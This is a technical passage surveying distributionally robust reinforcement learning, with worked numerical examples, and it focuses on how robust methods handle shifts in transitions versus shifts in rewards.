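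Liu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee an average shortfall below order d√H min(1/ρ, H)/√K on every problem of this kind. This holds for ρ up to ¾, horizons of at least 6 and enough episodes. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of √H. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is right when ρ is about 1/H, and that the upper bound is right when ρ stays constant as the horizon grows. Liu, Wang and Xu (2026) keep the same upper bound in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the version for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. They emphasize that the lower bound's dependence on ρ has no counterpart in the theory of standard linear MDPs.

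### Softer policies and softer uncertainty sets

DR-LSVI-UCB and We-DRIVE-U have to find the action with the highest Q-value, which can take a lot of computation when the actions are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's joint. DR-RPO penalizes the policy for differing from a reference policy π_ref. The best policy then has an explicit form, with probabilities proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(ηQ(s,a)). A larger η lets the policy differ more from π_ref. For example, a hospital could use its current treatment rule as π_ref.

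The proof of linearity still holds with the penalty, because the penalty enters the equation that computes V from Q, while the proof uses only the equation that computes Q from the reward and the next V. Gu and colleagues can therefore keep the formula φ·(θ + ν), with θ known and fixed as before. Their bound has the same order as DR-LSVI-UCB's, apart from an additional logarithmic dependence on the size of the action space.

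A bound of the same order holds for a version without a hard limit on the transitions. Nature may choose any factor distributions, but the objective adds a penalty of σ times their TV distance from the training ones. With a fail state, the worst case for each factor is E[min(V,σ)]. Suppose V is 4 or 8 with equal probability and σ = 5. Moving probability from 8 to the fail state lowers the value by 8 per unit moved and adds a penalty of 5, so the worst case moves all of it. Moving probability from 4 would lower the value by only 4 for the same penalty, so that probability stays, and the result is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. In this version the cut-off is σ for every factor, so one regression per step is enough.

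### When deployment reaches states absent from training

Without a fail state or some substitute, online robust learning can be impossible. Suppose the warehouse floor has a drain that is covered throughout training. At deployment the cover is missing, and at each step the robot has a small chance of dropping a wheel into the drain. One of two actions, reversing or turning, would free it more reliably than the other, but the robot can't learn which from any number of training episodes because it never enters the drain during training.

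Liu and colleagues formalize this problem, known as support shift, with an example from Lu and colleagues (2024). It has a good state that earns 1 per step and a bad state that earns nothing. In training, an agent in the good state always stays there. In the bad state, the agent has two actions with different chances of returning it to the good one, and the two versions of the problem differ only in which action is better. Any algorithm's average shortfall is at least of order ρH in at least one version, however large K is.

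Liu and colleagues put the difference between the two versions in the features φ, but their set-up assumes the learner knows φ. Giving each state-action pair its own feature and putting the difference in the unknown μ removes this inconsistency without changing the conclusion.

A fail state solves the problem because every action there is worth zero, so the agent has nothing to learn about it. It is also the worst place Nature can send the agent. The agent can therefore compute its worst case without knowing how to get out of the drain. The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for a permanent breakdown where the robot might lose only a few steps.

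### Learning from a fixed log

Wang, Shi and Chi (2024) do not assume a fail state in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, DROP, learns from a log of K past episodes. It keeps the full dual formula, including the minimum over states, and estimates θ from the logged rewards by ridge regression instead of taking it as given. Since the agent cannot explore, DROP subtracts a penalty from the estimated values of actions whose features are poorly covered in the log, whereas DR-LSVI-UCB adds a bonus.

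Its shortfall is at most of order dH²√(C/K). The number C, which is at least 1, measures how well the log covers each feature that the best robust policy would encounter under any kernel in the uncertainty set. If the log lacks one of those features entirely, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. For the robot, the bound is therefore useful only if the log already records what happens in the drain. Liu and Xu object that a similar condition in earlier offline work can't be checked in practice, because it refers to an unknown policy and infinitely many kernels.

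Their own offline paper uses a variance-weighted method to improve the rate to dH min(1/ρ, H)/√K, but Wang and colleagues point out that the method requires a log that explores every feature well. Neither method protects against a change in the reward. A longer log only makes DROP's estimate of the training θ more accurate.

### Where the fixed reward enters

The fixed reward enters these proofs through the term φ·θ, the zero value of the fail state and the range of V.

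In the formula Q = φ·(θ + ν), θ contains the weights of the training reward. If the deployment reward has weights θ′ instead, the immediate reward is wrong by φ·(θ′ − θ). The change also affects ν, because V includes all later rewards and Nature picks the worst transitions for that V. Suppose a new reward lowers the value of the better state in the earlier example from 8 to 3, while the other state is still worth 4. The transitions that were worst under the old reward move 0.1 of probability away from the state now worth 3, giving a mean of 3.2. Moving it away from the state worth 4 would now be worse, giving 3.1. The training calculation gave a worst-case mean of 5.2 and included neither outcome.

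The short dual formula also requires the fail state to be worth exactly zero and every other state to be worth at least that much. If the owner starts charging the equivalent of 2 for recovering a broken robot, the worst-case mean in the original example falls from 5.2 to 5.0. Rescaling the rewards does not always restore the assumption. Suppose each step of work earns between -1 and 0 and a broken robot earns 0, so the fail state has the highest value. Adding 1 to every reward brings them back between 0 and 1, but the broken robot then earns 1 at every step. DROP does not require the fail state to be worth zero, but it still computes the lowest value from the training reward.

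Finally, rewards between 0 and 1 keep V between 0 and H. DR-LSVI-UCB uses this range to limit its search for α, cap its estimates of Q and set the size of its exploration bonus. Range shrinkage also relies on the reward bounds, since the 1 in its inequality is the largest difference between two immediate rewards. If rewards at deployment can reach 2, the limit on the range of robust values rises from 1/ρ to 2/ρ. A designer who knows the new maximum in advance can divide all rewards by 2 and keep the proof, but will still need the new θ to compute the right policy.

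## Which reward changes a set of transition kernels can represent

A lower reward for each box and a higher chance of losing the box both reduce the warehouse robot's expected return. However, only some reward changes have an equivalent change in the transitions, and often the equivalence holds only for a single policy, or only after the designer has redefined the states. A designer who expects the reward to change therefore can't assume that a method robust to changes in the transitions will cover it, even with a large uncertainty set.

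### Two cases with no equivalent

In a task with a single decision (H = 1) and reward r(s,a), the value of an action is r(s,a), because the episode ends before the next state can matter. The worst case over all possible transition kernels therefore equals the training reward. If the reward is 1 in training and 0.5 at deployment, the robust guarantee is still 1. Grand-Clément uses an example of this kind, with a discount factor of 0, and leaves the transition probabilities unspecified because they are irrelevant. At the last step of any longer episode, the value of an action is also r(s,a).

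Suppose the agent makes ten decisions and always has the same two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. Both lead to the same distribution of next states and have the same uncertainty level. The worst-case value of the next state is then the same for both, so their robust Q-values differ by exactly 0.1 at every ρ, and the robust policy always picks the first action. Raising ρ only lowers the guaranteed value. If the first action's reward drops to 0.8 at deployment, this policy receives 0.1 less per step than it would from the second action, or 1.0 less over the ten steps.

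Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) found a similar asymmetry in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. They study an attacker who tries to make an agent adopt a particular policy by altering either the rewards or the transitions of the environment in which the agent plans. The tasks never end, the agent maximizes its average reward, and every policy keeps returning to every state. Under these conditions, some change in the rewards always makes the attacker's policy optimal, but a suitable change in the transitions is harder to compute and may not exist.

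In the example with two actions, an attacker can make the second action optimal by lowering the first action's reward by slightly more than 0.1. But if the two rewards are the same in every state, no kernel can make the second action optimal, because an agent that always takes the first action earns 1 per step whichever states it visits.

### When the reward depends on the next state

If the reward is r(s,a,s′), a new kernel can change the value of even a single decision. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a seller who can store two units of a product. Suppose the seller starts with none, orders two for a total of 8, and charges customers 8 per unit. The last column adds a price cut to their example.

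| Units demanded | Units left | Probability | Profit at a price of 8 | Profit at a price of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 25% | −8 | −8 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 8 | 4 |

The mean profit is 0 at the old price and −2 at the new one. Weaker demand can also reduce the mean profit at the old price to −2, for example if the chance of selling nothing rises to 50% and the chance of selling one unit falls to 25%. For a single order, a change in the transitions can therefore represent the price cut.

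A change in demand can't reproduce the change in reward over several orders, because weaker demand also leaves more stock for the next day, 1.25 units on average instead of 1. Even in one step, the kernel can represent only some reward changes, because the mean profit at the old prices lies between −8 and 8 whatever the demand. If the supplier raised the cost of the order from 8 to 20, the mean profit would fall to −12, which is outside that range.

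With rewards of this kind, a dynamics shift can also change the mean reward in ways that training data do not reveal. Suppose engineers know only that driving fast on the dry floor, where the robot arrives upright 95% of the time, earns an immediate reward of 0.3 on average. The reward could be 0.3 for every trip, about 0.32 for an upright arrival and nothing for a skid, or, oddly, about 0.26 for an upright arrival and 1 for a skid. On the sealed floor, where only 40% of fast trips end upright, the mean rewards under these three schemes would be 0.3, 0.13 and 0.71.

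*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that, if rewards can take any value, two reward functions that are indistinguishable in training can differ by any amount at deployment wherever the two kernels differ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result and concludes that such training data are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to a new environment. A proof that fixes r(s,a) avoids this problem by assuming that the mean reward does not depend on the kernel.

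### A different correction for every policy

For a single fixed policy, any change in the transitions has an exact equivalent in the reward. Let P be the training kernel, P′ the deployment kernel and V′ the policy's value under P′, and write PV′ for the expected value of V′ at the next state under P. The Bellman equation at deployment is then

V′ = r + γP′V′ = [r + γ(P′ − P)V′] + γPV′.

The right-hand side is the Bellman equation for the old kernel with the new reward in square brackets. Changing P to P′ therefore has the same effect on this policy's value as keeping P and adding γ(P′ − P)V′ to the reward. This added term is the discounted change in the expected value of the next state. With a finite horizon, γ is 1 and V′ is the value from the next step onward.

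This identity is the main step in the simulation lemma, the usual name for bounds like the earlier one on D_1. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002). *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the same step as a discounted sum of one-step errors, accumulated under one kernel and measured with the other kernel's value function. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a separate term for a difference in rewards.

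The earlier agent earns 1 per step over ten steps and, at deployment, has a 10% chance of entering the fail state after each step. The correction at step h is −0.1 times the value of the remaining steps, which changes the reward from 1 to 0.9 to the power 10 − h. The corrected reward rises from about 0.39 at the first step, where a failure would lose the most future reward, to 1 at the last, where there is no future reward to lose. These rewards add up to 6.5, the same total as before.

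A second policy that earns 0.5 per step with the same risk of failure has half as much reward to lose, so its correction is half as large. With the first policy's corrections, we would predict a total of about 1.5 for it, but it would really earn about 3.3. A reward function that reproduces the effect of new transitions for one policy therefore generally gives the wrong totals for others. As a partial exception, if we compute the correction from the value function of the best deployment policy, that policy is also optimal under the old kernel with the corrected reward. But we would have to solve the deployment problem before we could compute this correction.

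The same difficulty arises when a designer tries to represent a reward loss by a risk of failure, because a risk that matches the loss for one policy may not match it for another. For the policy that earns 1 per step, a loss of 0.2 per step reduces the total to 8, and so does a failure risk of about 5% per step. For the policy that earns 0.5 per step, the same loss reduces the total to 3, but the same failure risk reduces it to 4.

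Uncertainty sets for rewards and for transitions differ in a similar way. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) show that planning for uncertain rewards can be equivalent to subtracting a penalty that depends only on the policy's action probabilities. Suppose there are two actions and the vector of errors in their rewards has length at most 0.1. A policy that always takes one action can lose 0.1 per step, while one that chooses each half the time can lose only about 0.07. For uncertain transitions, Derman and colleagues need a penalty that also depends on the value function. This part disappears at the last step, when there is no later value to lose, but the reward penalty remains.

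### A reward correction that doesn't need the value function

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, use a different correction, which they can estimate without knowing V′. Their method, Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC), trains an agent mostly in a source environment, such as a simulator, with a little experience from the target. To the reward that the two environments share, they add

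Δr = log P_target(s′|s,a) − log P_source(s′|s,a).

The agent thus loses reward for transitions that are common in the simulator but rare in the target. The formula comes from seeking a policy whose trajectories in the simulator resemble high-reward trajectories in the target, as measured by KL divergence. The full objective also contains a bonus for choosing actions at random.

DARC estimates Δr with two classifiers that predict which environment a record came from. One takes the state, action and next state as input, and the other takes only the state and action. Δr is the first classifier's log-odds minus the second's. Without the second classifier, a record might look typical of the simulator only because the agent visits that state more often there.

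When the robot drives fast, Δr is −0.87 if it arrives upright and 2.48 if it skids, which averages −0.70 on the dry floor. When it drives slowly, Δr is −0.05. Without the bonus for randomness, the modified values are 0.27 for fast driving and 0.65 for slow driving, so the robot learns to drive slowly. That is the right choice on the sealed floor, where the real values are 0.58 for fast driving and 0.665 for slow driving. In this case the correction leads to the right action, although the modified values are wrong.

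DARC also penalizes harmless changes. If the sealed floor only changed which of two equally good packing tables the robot reached, the exact correction γ(P′ − P)V′ would be zero, but Δr would still be negative on average.

DARC's guarantee requires two conditions, one of which is that every transition possible in the target must also be possible in the source. The robot example violates this condition because a slow robot never skids on the dry floor but skids 5% of the time on the sealed one. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise to the source dynamics if they are not random enough.

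The best target policy's return in the source must also be within 2R_max√(ε/2) of its return in the target. Here R_max is the largest possible return, including the bonus for randomness, and ε limits how far the dynamics may diverge along a policy's trajectories. DARC's policy then earns a return in the target within 4R_max√(ε/2) of the best policy's. This bound is 40% of R_max when ε is 0.02 and 100% when ε is 0.125. If returns are never negative, the guarantee rules out no policy once ε reaches 0.125.

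DARC did well on some changes that a designer might have expected to handle by rewriting the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a task reward of zero in a source environment where every episode lasted 300 steps. In the target, an episode ended when the robot fell. With only DARC's correction as its reward, the humanoid learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode. They also tested three robots that each had a disabled joint in the target and a fourth that met an obstacle there. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat an agent trained directly in the target, with a fifth to a tenth as much target experience.

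DARC performed worse under larger shifts. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised gravity by half in the target. On the HalfCheetah task, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, DARC's policy achieved a return of 4,897 in the source but only 653 in the target, where the optimum was 6,894. They explain that DARC makes the agent's path through the source resemble a good path through the target, but the same actions may not produce that path under the target's dynamics. They added a second stage that imitates the sequence of states instead of the actions, which raised the target return to 4,093.

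Neither method learns from the target's rewards, so neither would adjust if the owner changed the rewards there. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that a related method performs well under "reward shifts", but these consisted of replacing the rewards in 30% of the source records with random numbers. The deployment objective stayed the same, so the experiment tested whether the method tolerates bad training data.

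### Storing the reward in the next state

Conversely, any reward shift can be translated exactly into a dynamics shift on a larger state space, and the same translation holds for every policy. Each next state becomes a pair (s′,x), where x is the reward the agent has just earned, and the agent collects x when it arrives. The reward function always returns the recorded x, so it never changes. If the owner cuts the reward for a delivery from 1 to 0.8, a successful delivery leads to (s′,0.8) instead of (s′,1).

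Ma and Yu prove a version of this using states that record the previous state, the action, the new state and the reward. For every policy in the original problem, the enlarged problem has a corresponding policy with the same distribution of returns. They need the whole distribution because they study risk, and replacing the seller's profits of −8, 0 and 8 with their mean of 0 would hide the chance of a loss. In their construction the agent collects each reward one step late, so they divide the rewards by γ to compensate. With a finite horizon, one would instead add a final step to collect the last reward.

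Grand-Clément describes a related construction that adds a fictitious state for each combination of state, action and next state. Since the agent then earns a reward only every other period, he replaces γ with √γ. These states record which transition occurred but not its reward, so an uncertain reward remains uncertain under this construction. He notes that the rewards at different fictitious states may be linked, for example if one price cut affects them all. Nature then cannot choose each reward separately, but the usual efficient algorithms require that it can.

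Storing the amount itself is compatible with the linear MDP. Let each factor distribution μ̃_i cover pairs of next state and reward, so that

P̃(s′,x|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ̃_i(s′,x).

The mean immediate reward is then Σ_i φ_i(s,a)θ_i, where θ_i is the mean of x under factor i. This is the original formula φ(s,a)·θ, but the weights θ are now part of the kernel, so Nature can change them by changing μ̃. For the robot, the factor for slow driving always records 0 and the factor for fast driving always records 0.3. Medium driving records 0 half the time and 0.3 the other half, so its mean is still 0.15, although the robot no longer earns exactly 0.15 on every trip.

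Some algorithms, including Liu and Xu's, need a reward that is linear in the features of the current state and action. If the agent collects x one step late, the 2d products xφ_i and (1 − x)φ_i suffice as features. They are non-negative and sum to one when x lies between 0 and 1. Weights of 1 on the first d features and 0 on the rest give a reward of x, and using each μ̃_i twice leaves the transitions unchanged. So a robust method that assumes a fixed reward can, in principle, handle a reward shift.

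### The price of the larger uncertainty set

The drawback of this translation comes from the uncertainty set. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step of training, and the designer wants to protect against losing 0.2 per step. Over ten steps, that loss alone would reduce the value from 10 to 8.

A reward of exactly 0.8 at every step is at TV distance 1 from a reward of exactly 1, because the two never coincide. But a reward that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise has the same mean as the constant 0.8 and is at distance 0.2 from the constant 1. A TV ball with ρ = 0.2 on the enlarged state space therefore contains a kernel that represents the loss in mean reward.

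The ball also contains much worse kernels. Nature can send the same 20% to a fail state with a recorded reward of 0. The agent then loses both the current reward and all later ones. If W_h is the worst-case value from step h onward, then

W_h = 0.8(1 + W_{h+1}), with W_{H+1} = 0.

With H = 10, this gives 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰, or about 3.57. The designer wanted protection against a fall from 10 to 8, but got a guarantee of less than half of 8. The table compares this with the ordinary robust model, in which Nature can cause a failure but can't change the current reward.

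| What changes | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Only the reward, by 0.2 per step | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| Only the transitions, with ρ = 0.2 | 1 | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Pairs of next state and reward, with ρ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.57 | 4.00 |

If the reward falls by 0.2 and the transitions stay the same, the agent would earn 8 at H = 10, so the ordinary robust guarantee of 4.46 still holds. The guarantee is low because it allows for breakdowns, and when none happen, the difference can cover other losses. Over a short horizon this margin can be too small. Over three steps, for example, the guarantee is 2.44 but the agent would earn only 2.4. The margin also doesn't help if the breakdowns happen and the reward falls as well.

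A guarantee can also be valid when the agent has chosen the wrong policy. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, storing the reward reduces the gap between the two worst-case values from 0.1 to 0.1(1 − ρ), but the first action still has the higher value for every ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.2, the guarantee now covers a fall in the first reward to 0.8, but the robust policy would still choose the first action when the second is better. To change that choice, the designer has to specify that the first reward is less certain than the second. Setting separate limits for rewards and transitions allows this, and also avoids guarding against transition failures when only the reward is in doubt.

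### Reward values that never occur in training

With KL divergence, storing the reward can fail to protect against a reward shift at all. Grand-Clément's definition of KL sets requires every deployment distribution to give zero probability to any outcome that had zero probability in training. If the agent always earned 1 in training, no KL set contains a kernel under which it earns 0 or 0.8, so the worst-case value in the ten-step example would stay at 10 however large the radius. Sets based on the χ² divergence have the same restriction.

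If some training steps had a reward of 0, Nature can make them more common. Raising their share from 1% to 20% takes a KL radius of about 0.43. A designer could also add a small probability of zero reward to the training model by hand, but the radius needed would then depend on that arbitrary probability. If the designer chose one in a million instead of 1%, the radius would be about 2.26. Neither approach covers a new charge that results in a reward missing from both the records and the designer's additions.

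A set defined by Wasserstein distance can include new reward amounts. Lowering every reward from 1 to 0.8 moves all the probability by 0.2 along the reward scale, so the set can include this change without including a fall to 0 at every step. But the stored pairs also contain physical states, so the designer has to decide what change in reward counts as equal to, for example, moving the robot by one centimetre.

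## Robust methods that perturb rewards and transitions together

Storing the reward in the next state makes a single radius cover two different kinds of change, and the resulting guarantee can be far too low. A designer can avoid this by giving the rewards an uncertainty set of their own. The goal is then

max over π of min over (r,P) in U of V(π,r,P),

where U contains pairs of a reward function and a kernel. This is easy to compute if Nature's choice of reward does not restrict its choice of kernel. How much it changes the agent's behaviour depends on the shape of the reward set, and the most obvious shape often changes nothing.

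### The joint Bellman update

Suppose Nature chooses the reward and the next-state distribution independently, and does so separately for each state and action. The lowest possible sum is then the sum of the two lowest terms:

Q_h(s,a) = min r_h(s,a) + min E[V_{h+1}(s′)].

The first minimum is over the possible rewards for (s,a), and the second is over the possible next-state distributions. With a discount factor, γ multiplies the second term. Grand-Clément shows that the main results for robust MDPs also hold for sets of this form, including the existence of an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The sets need not be convex, so a designer can list a few possible rewards for each action.

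In the warehouse example, the floor may again be dry or slippery, but now the owner may also introduce the damage charge, which removes the speed bonus of 0.3 and lowers the reward for an upright arrival from 0.7 to 0.6. In the worst case, the floor is slippery and the charge applies, so fast driving is worth 0.24 and slow driving 0.57. The robot still drives slowly, as it did under the ordinary robust model, but its guarantee falls from 0.665 to 0.57. The new guarantee holds when the charge applies on a dry floor, where slow driving earns 0.6, less than the old guarantee promised.

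### Uncertain reward weights in a linear MDP

In a linear MDP, the reward is φ·θ, so a designer can represent uncertain rewards as uncertainty about θ. Suppose each weight θ_i may fall by up to ε_i. Because the features are non-negative, lowering every weight as far as possible gives the lowest reward for every state and action. The robust Q-function is then

Q_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·(θ_h − ε_h + ν_h),

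which is still linear. The formula for ν_h is the same as before, but the next value V_{h+1} now includes the lower rewards. Since θ − ε is the worst choice everywhere, it makes no difference whether Nature must commit to one θ for the whole warehouse or may choose again at each shelf.

An engineer can therefore run the algorithm of Liu and Xu with θ − ε in place of θ. Their guarantee still holds if the lowered rewards stay between 0 and 1 and the fail state still has value zero. A penalty for driving slowly would break the first condition, because the reward for slow driving is already 0 and would become negative. The engineer would then need the longer dual formula.

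A designer may instead think that the weights are unlikely to all be wrong at once, and let θ lie anywhere within a Euclidean distance ε of its training value. For a given state and action, the worst error points in the opposite direction to the features and costs ε‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ is the length of the feature vector. The Bellman update becomes

Q_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·(θ_h + ν_h) − ε‖φ(s,a)‖.

This function is no longer linear in the features. With ρ = 0.1, the robust values of slow, medium and fast driving were 0.63, 0.7625 and 0.895. If ε is also 0.1 and only the rewards at the shelf are uncertain, they fall to 0.53, 0.692 and 0.795. Medium driving was worth the average of the other two, but is now worth more than their average of 0.6625. It loses only 0.071, while the other two lose 0.1 each, because its feature vector (½, ½) has length 0.71.

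The loss of linearity does little harm to learning. Because φ is known, the agent can calculate the extra term exactly. It can still regress the capped next-state values on the features, because that step relies on linear transitions and works for any V. If the designer sets negative worst-case rewards to zero and exempts the fail state, the worst-case reward is another known function with values between 0 and 1. The bound of order d²H²/√K then applies to the joint worst case, under the same condition on the features.

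However, this update lets Nature choose a different θ for each state and action. Suppose the robot makes one slow trip and one fast trip, and a single unknown θ applies to both. The features of the two trips add up to (1, 1), so the most the robot can lose is 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The update instead subtracts 0.1 for each trip, or 0.2 in total.

All this assumes, as Gu and colleagues still do, that the agent knows the training θ. If it doesn't, but the rewards are deterministic, it can work out θ exactly from d records with linearly independent features. If the rewards are noisy, it can estimate θ by regressing them on the features, as Wang and colleagues do. The error in this estimate shrinks like 1/√K, as does the error in ν, so the agent needs a larger exploration bonus, but the order of the bound need not change.

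### When reward robustness leaves the policy unchanged

A designer who has no idea which rewards will change may let all of them fall by the same ε. Each policy then loses Hε over a fixed horizon, so the ranking stays the same. This holds under every transition kernel, so the designer would get the same policy from a method that ignores reward uncertainty, and could subtract Hε from its guarantee afterwards. The ranking also stays the same in discounted problems that never end, where each policy loses ε/(1 − γ).

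The Euclidean ball has the same problem. In an ordinary table of states and actions, each pair has its own feature and every feature vector has length 1, so the update subtracts ε for every pair.

Unequal radii can change the policy. In the earlier example, the two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9 and identical transitions. If the designer thinks that only the first reward is uncertain and that it may fall by 0.2, the robust policy picks the second action.

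Exempting some states from the reward perturbation also matters because it can make the agent take more risk. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step but has a 10% chance after each step of entering a fail state, where the agent earns nothing from then on. Another policy earns 0.7 per step and never fails. Over ten steps, the risky policy earns about 6.5 on average and the safe one earns 7. Now let every reward fall by 0.2, except in the fail state. The risky policy runs for only about 6.5 steps on average, so it loses 1.3 and its value drops to 5.2. The safe policy runs for all ten steps, so it loses 2 and its value drops to 5. The reward-robust agent therefore picks the policy that is more likely to fail. If the fail state also lost 0.2 per step, the safe policy would still have the higher value, 5 compared with 4.5.

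The errors can also be limited jointly. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman et al., 2023) keeps the transitions fixed and requires the vector of reward errors across all state-action pairs to have length at most α. A policy's worst-case return is then its ordinary return minus α‖d‖, where d lists how often it visits each pair. With α = 0.1, a policy that visits one pair ten times can lose up to 1, while one that visits ten different pairs once each can lose only about 0.32. Maximizing the worst-case return therefore favours policies that spread their visits across more pairs.

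The usual Bellman update can't compute this worst case, because it gives Nature a fresh budget in every state. It would subtract 1 from the value of both policies. Gadot and colleagues instead calculate how often a policy visits each state-action pair and improve the policy by gradient steps. They tested the method on two simulated control tasks, Mountain Car and a four-legged robot, in which the agent is penalised for being inside a zone. Their agent trained with the zone in one place and was tested with it in others. When the zone moved far, their agent outperformed both a standard agent and one that had trained with many different zones.

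### Reward uncertainty as regularization

Engineers often regularize a policy by subtracting a penalty on it from the objective, usually to encourage exploration or stabilize learning. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that this is equivalent to optimizing for the worst-case rewards when the transition kernel is known and the reward errors in each state are independent of those in other states. The penalty in each state equals the largest expected loss that the errors can cause there. If the vector of errors for the actions in state s has length at most α, the penalty is α‖π_s‖, where π_s is the vector of action probabilities.

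With rewards of 1 and 0.9 again and α = 0.2, an agent that always takes the first action is guaranteed 0.8 per step. The best robust policy takes that action 69% of the time and is guaranteed about 0.82. If the first reward falls to 0.8, this policy earns 0.83. Randomizing helps because Nature must then divide its budget between the two actions.

Common regularizers also have matching reward sets, but these sets depend on the policy. Derman and colleagues derive the set for a KL penalty, which DR-RPO uses to keep its policy close to a reference. Suppose the reference policy takes each of two actions half the time, the new policy takes the first 90% of the time, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The worst case in the matching set lowers the first reward by ln 1.8, or about 0.59, and raises the second by ln 5, or about 1.61. These numbers change whenever the policy does, so although the equivalence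 is correct, an engineer can't use it to tell which price changes a given KL penalty covers.

If the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty in state s becomes

α_r‖π_s‖ + γα_P‖V‖‖π_s‖,

where α_r and α_P are the radii for rewards and transitions, and ‖V‖ is the length of the vector of all state values. The second term can be too large, because the ball of kernels includes "probabilities" that don't sum to one. If every state were worth the same, no real change in the transitions could matter, but the penalty would still be positive. Kumar and colleagues (2022) restrict the set to genuine probabilities, which makes the method less conservative but slower.

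The radius α_P must also be small for repeated updates to converge. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, Derman and colleagues' condition limits α_P to less than about 0.001.

In return, the agent doesn't have to search for the worst case at every update. On a 5 × 5 grid, planning took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 118.6 seconds with a standard robust method.

In their experiments, Derman and colleagues took the worst case separately for each state-action pair and gave every pair the same radii. The update then subtracts α_r + γα_P‖V‖ from the value of every action in every state. Like other equal reductions, this wouldn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. Their learning tasks do end, for example when a rover reaches its goal or hits a rock, so the subtraction penalizes each extra step. They found that the regularized agents handled changed dynamics about as well as standard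 robust agents, and usually better than ordinary ones. But they didn't change the rewards in these robustness tests, and the equal radii gave the agents no protection against a change in which action earns the most reward.

### A planner with two uncertainty budgets

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state, and more often simulates the actions that look promising. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (ICML 2025) introduces a robust version, Robust-Power-UCT. It applies the joint Bellman update to each action, with separate budgets for transitions and rewards, then combines the action values using a power mean, an average that gives extra weight to higher values.

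The error in the expected value estimate at the starting state is at most a constant times n^(−1/2), where n is the number of simulations, so four times as many simulations halve the bound. Non-robust tree search has the same rate. The constant may depend on the number of states and actions and on the search depth, but the proof does not determine how. The theorem covers both the reward and transition budgets, but the experiments used only the transition budget.

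In the Gambler's Problem, the agent starts with 5 units and bets until it has 10 or nothing. Planning used a chance of winning each bet that differed from the real one. The robust versions had steadier success rates than the ordinary planner, which made a single large bet when the assumed chance was at least 50%. The paper attributes this steadiness to the robust versions' smaller bets, but smaller bets cannot explain it when the real odds are poor. If each bet wins 40% of the time, staking all 5 units reaches the target 40% of the time, and no strategy does better. Staking one unit at a time succeeds only about 12% of the time.

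In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, and with some probability it slips and makes a random move. The table gives success rates for some combinations of the slip probability assumed in planning and the real slip probability.

| Assumed slip | Real slip | Ordinary | Robust, TV | Robust, χ² | Robust, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 71% | 71% | 62% | 72% |
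| 0 | 0.5 | 34% | 39% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | 18% | 55% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 12% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 7% | 8% | 18% | 20% |

When the planner's model had a slip probability of 0.3, the robust χ² and Wasserstein versions did much better than the ordinary one, even when that probability was correct. On ice with a real slip probability of 0.3, the ordinary planner succeeded 71% of the time when its model wrongly had no slipping, but only 10% when its model had the right probability. The 4,000 simulations were probably too few to search a slippery grid well, so the robust versions may have helped by improving a noisy search rather than by protecting the agent from a change at deployment.

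The paper describes a third test, on when to exercise a financial option, as a test of "reward robustness", but the test varied only the probability that the price rises at each step. The payoff for exercising at a given price stayed the same, so in this report's terms it was another dynamics shift.

### Adapting to known changes in rewards and dynamics

When engineers can find out what has changed, they may not need to plan for a worst case. Successor features let an agent reuse what it has learned when the rewards change. The agent learns how much of each reward feature it can expect to collect under a given policy. When the feature weights change, it multiplies these amounts by the new weights to get new Q-values without further training. The standard method assumes that the transitions stay the same.

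*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of transition weights, p, to the list of reward weights, w. It estimates an action's value as Q = pᵀτw, where τ is a matrix that the agent learns for each reference policy and its associated dynamics. In a new task, the agent puts in the new p and w, compares the estimates for several reference policies, and takes the action with the highest one. The estimate is approximate even if τ is perfect, because it uses the new p only for the first step and the old dynamics for the rest.

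Their bound on the lost value is much more sensitive to the transitions than to the rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, all weight vectors have length 1, and reward features have length at most 1. A distance of x between the old and new reward weights can then add as much as 20x to the bound, while a difference of x between the transition kernels, summed over next states, can add as much as 2,000x. Values in such a task lie between −10 and 10, so the lost value can't exceed 20, and the bound is vacuous once the kernels differ by 0.01.

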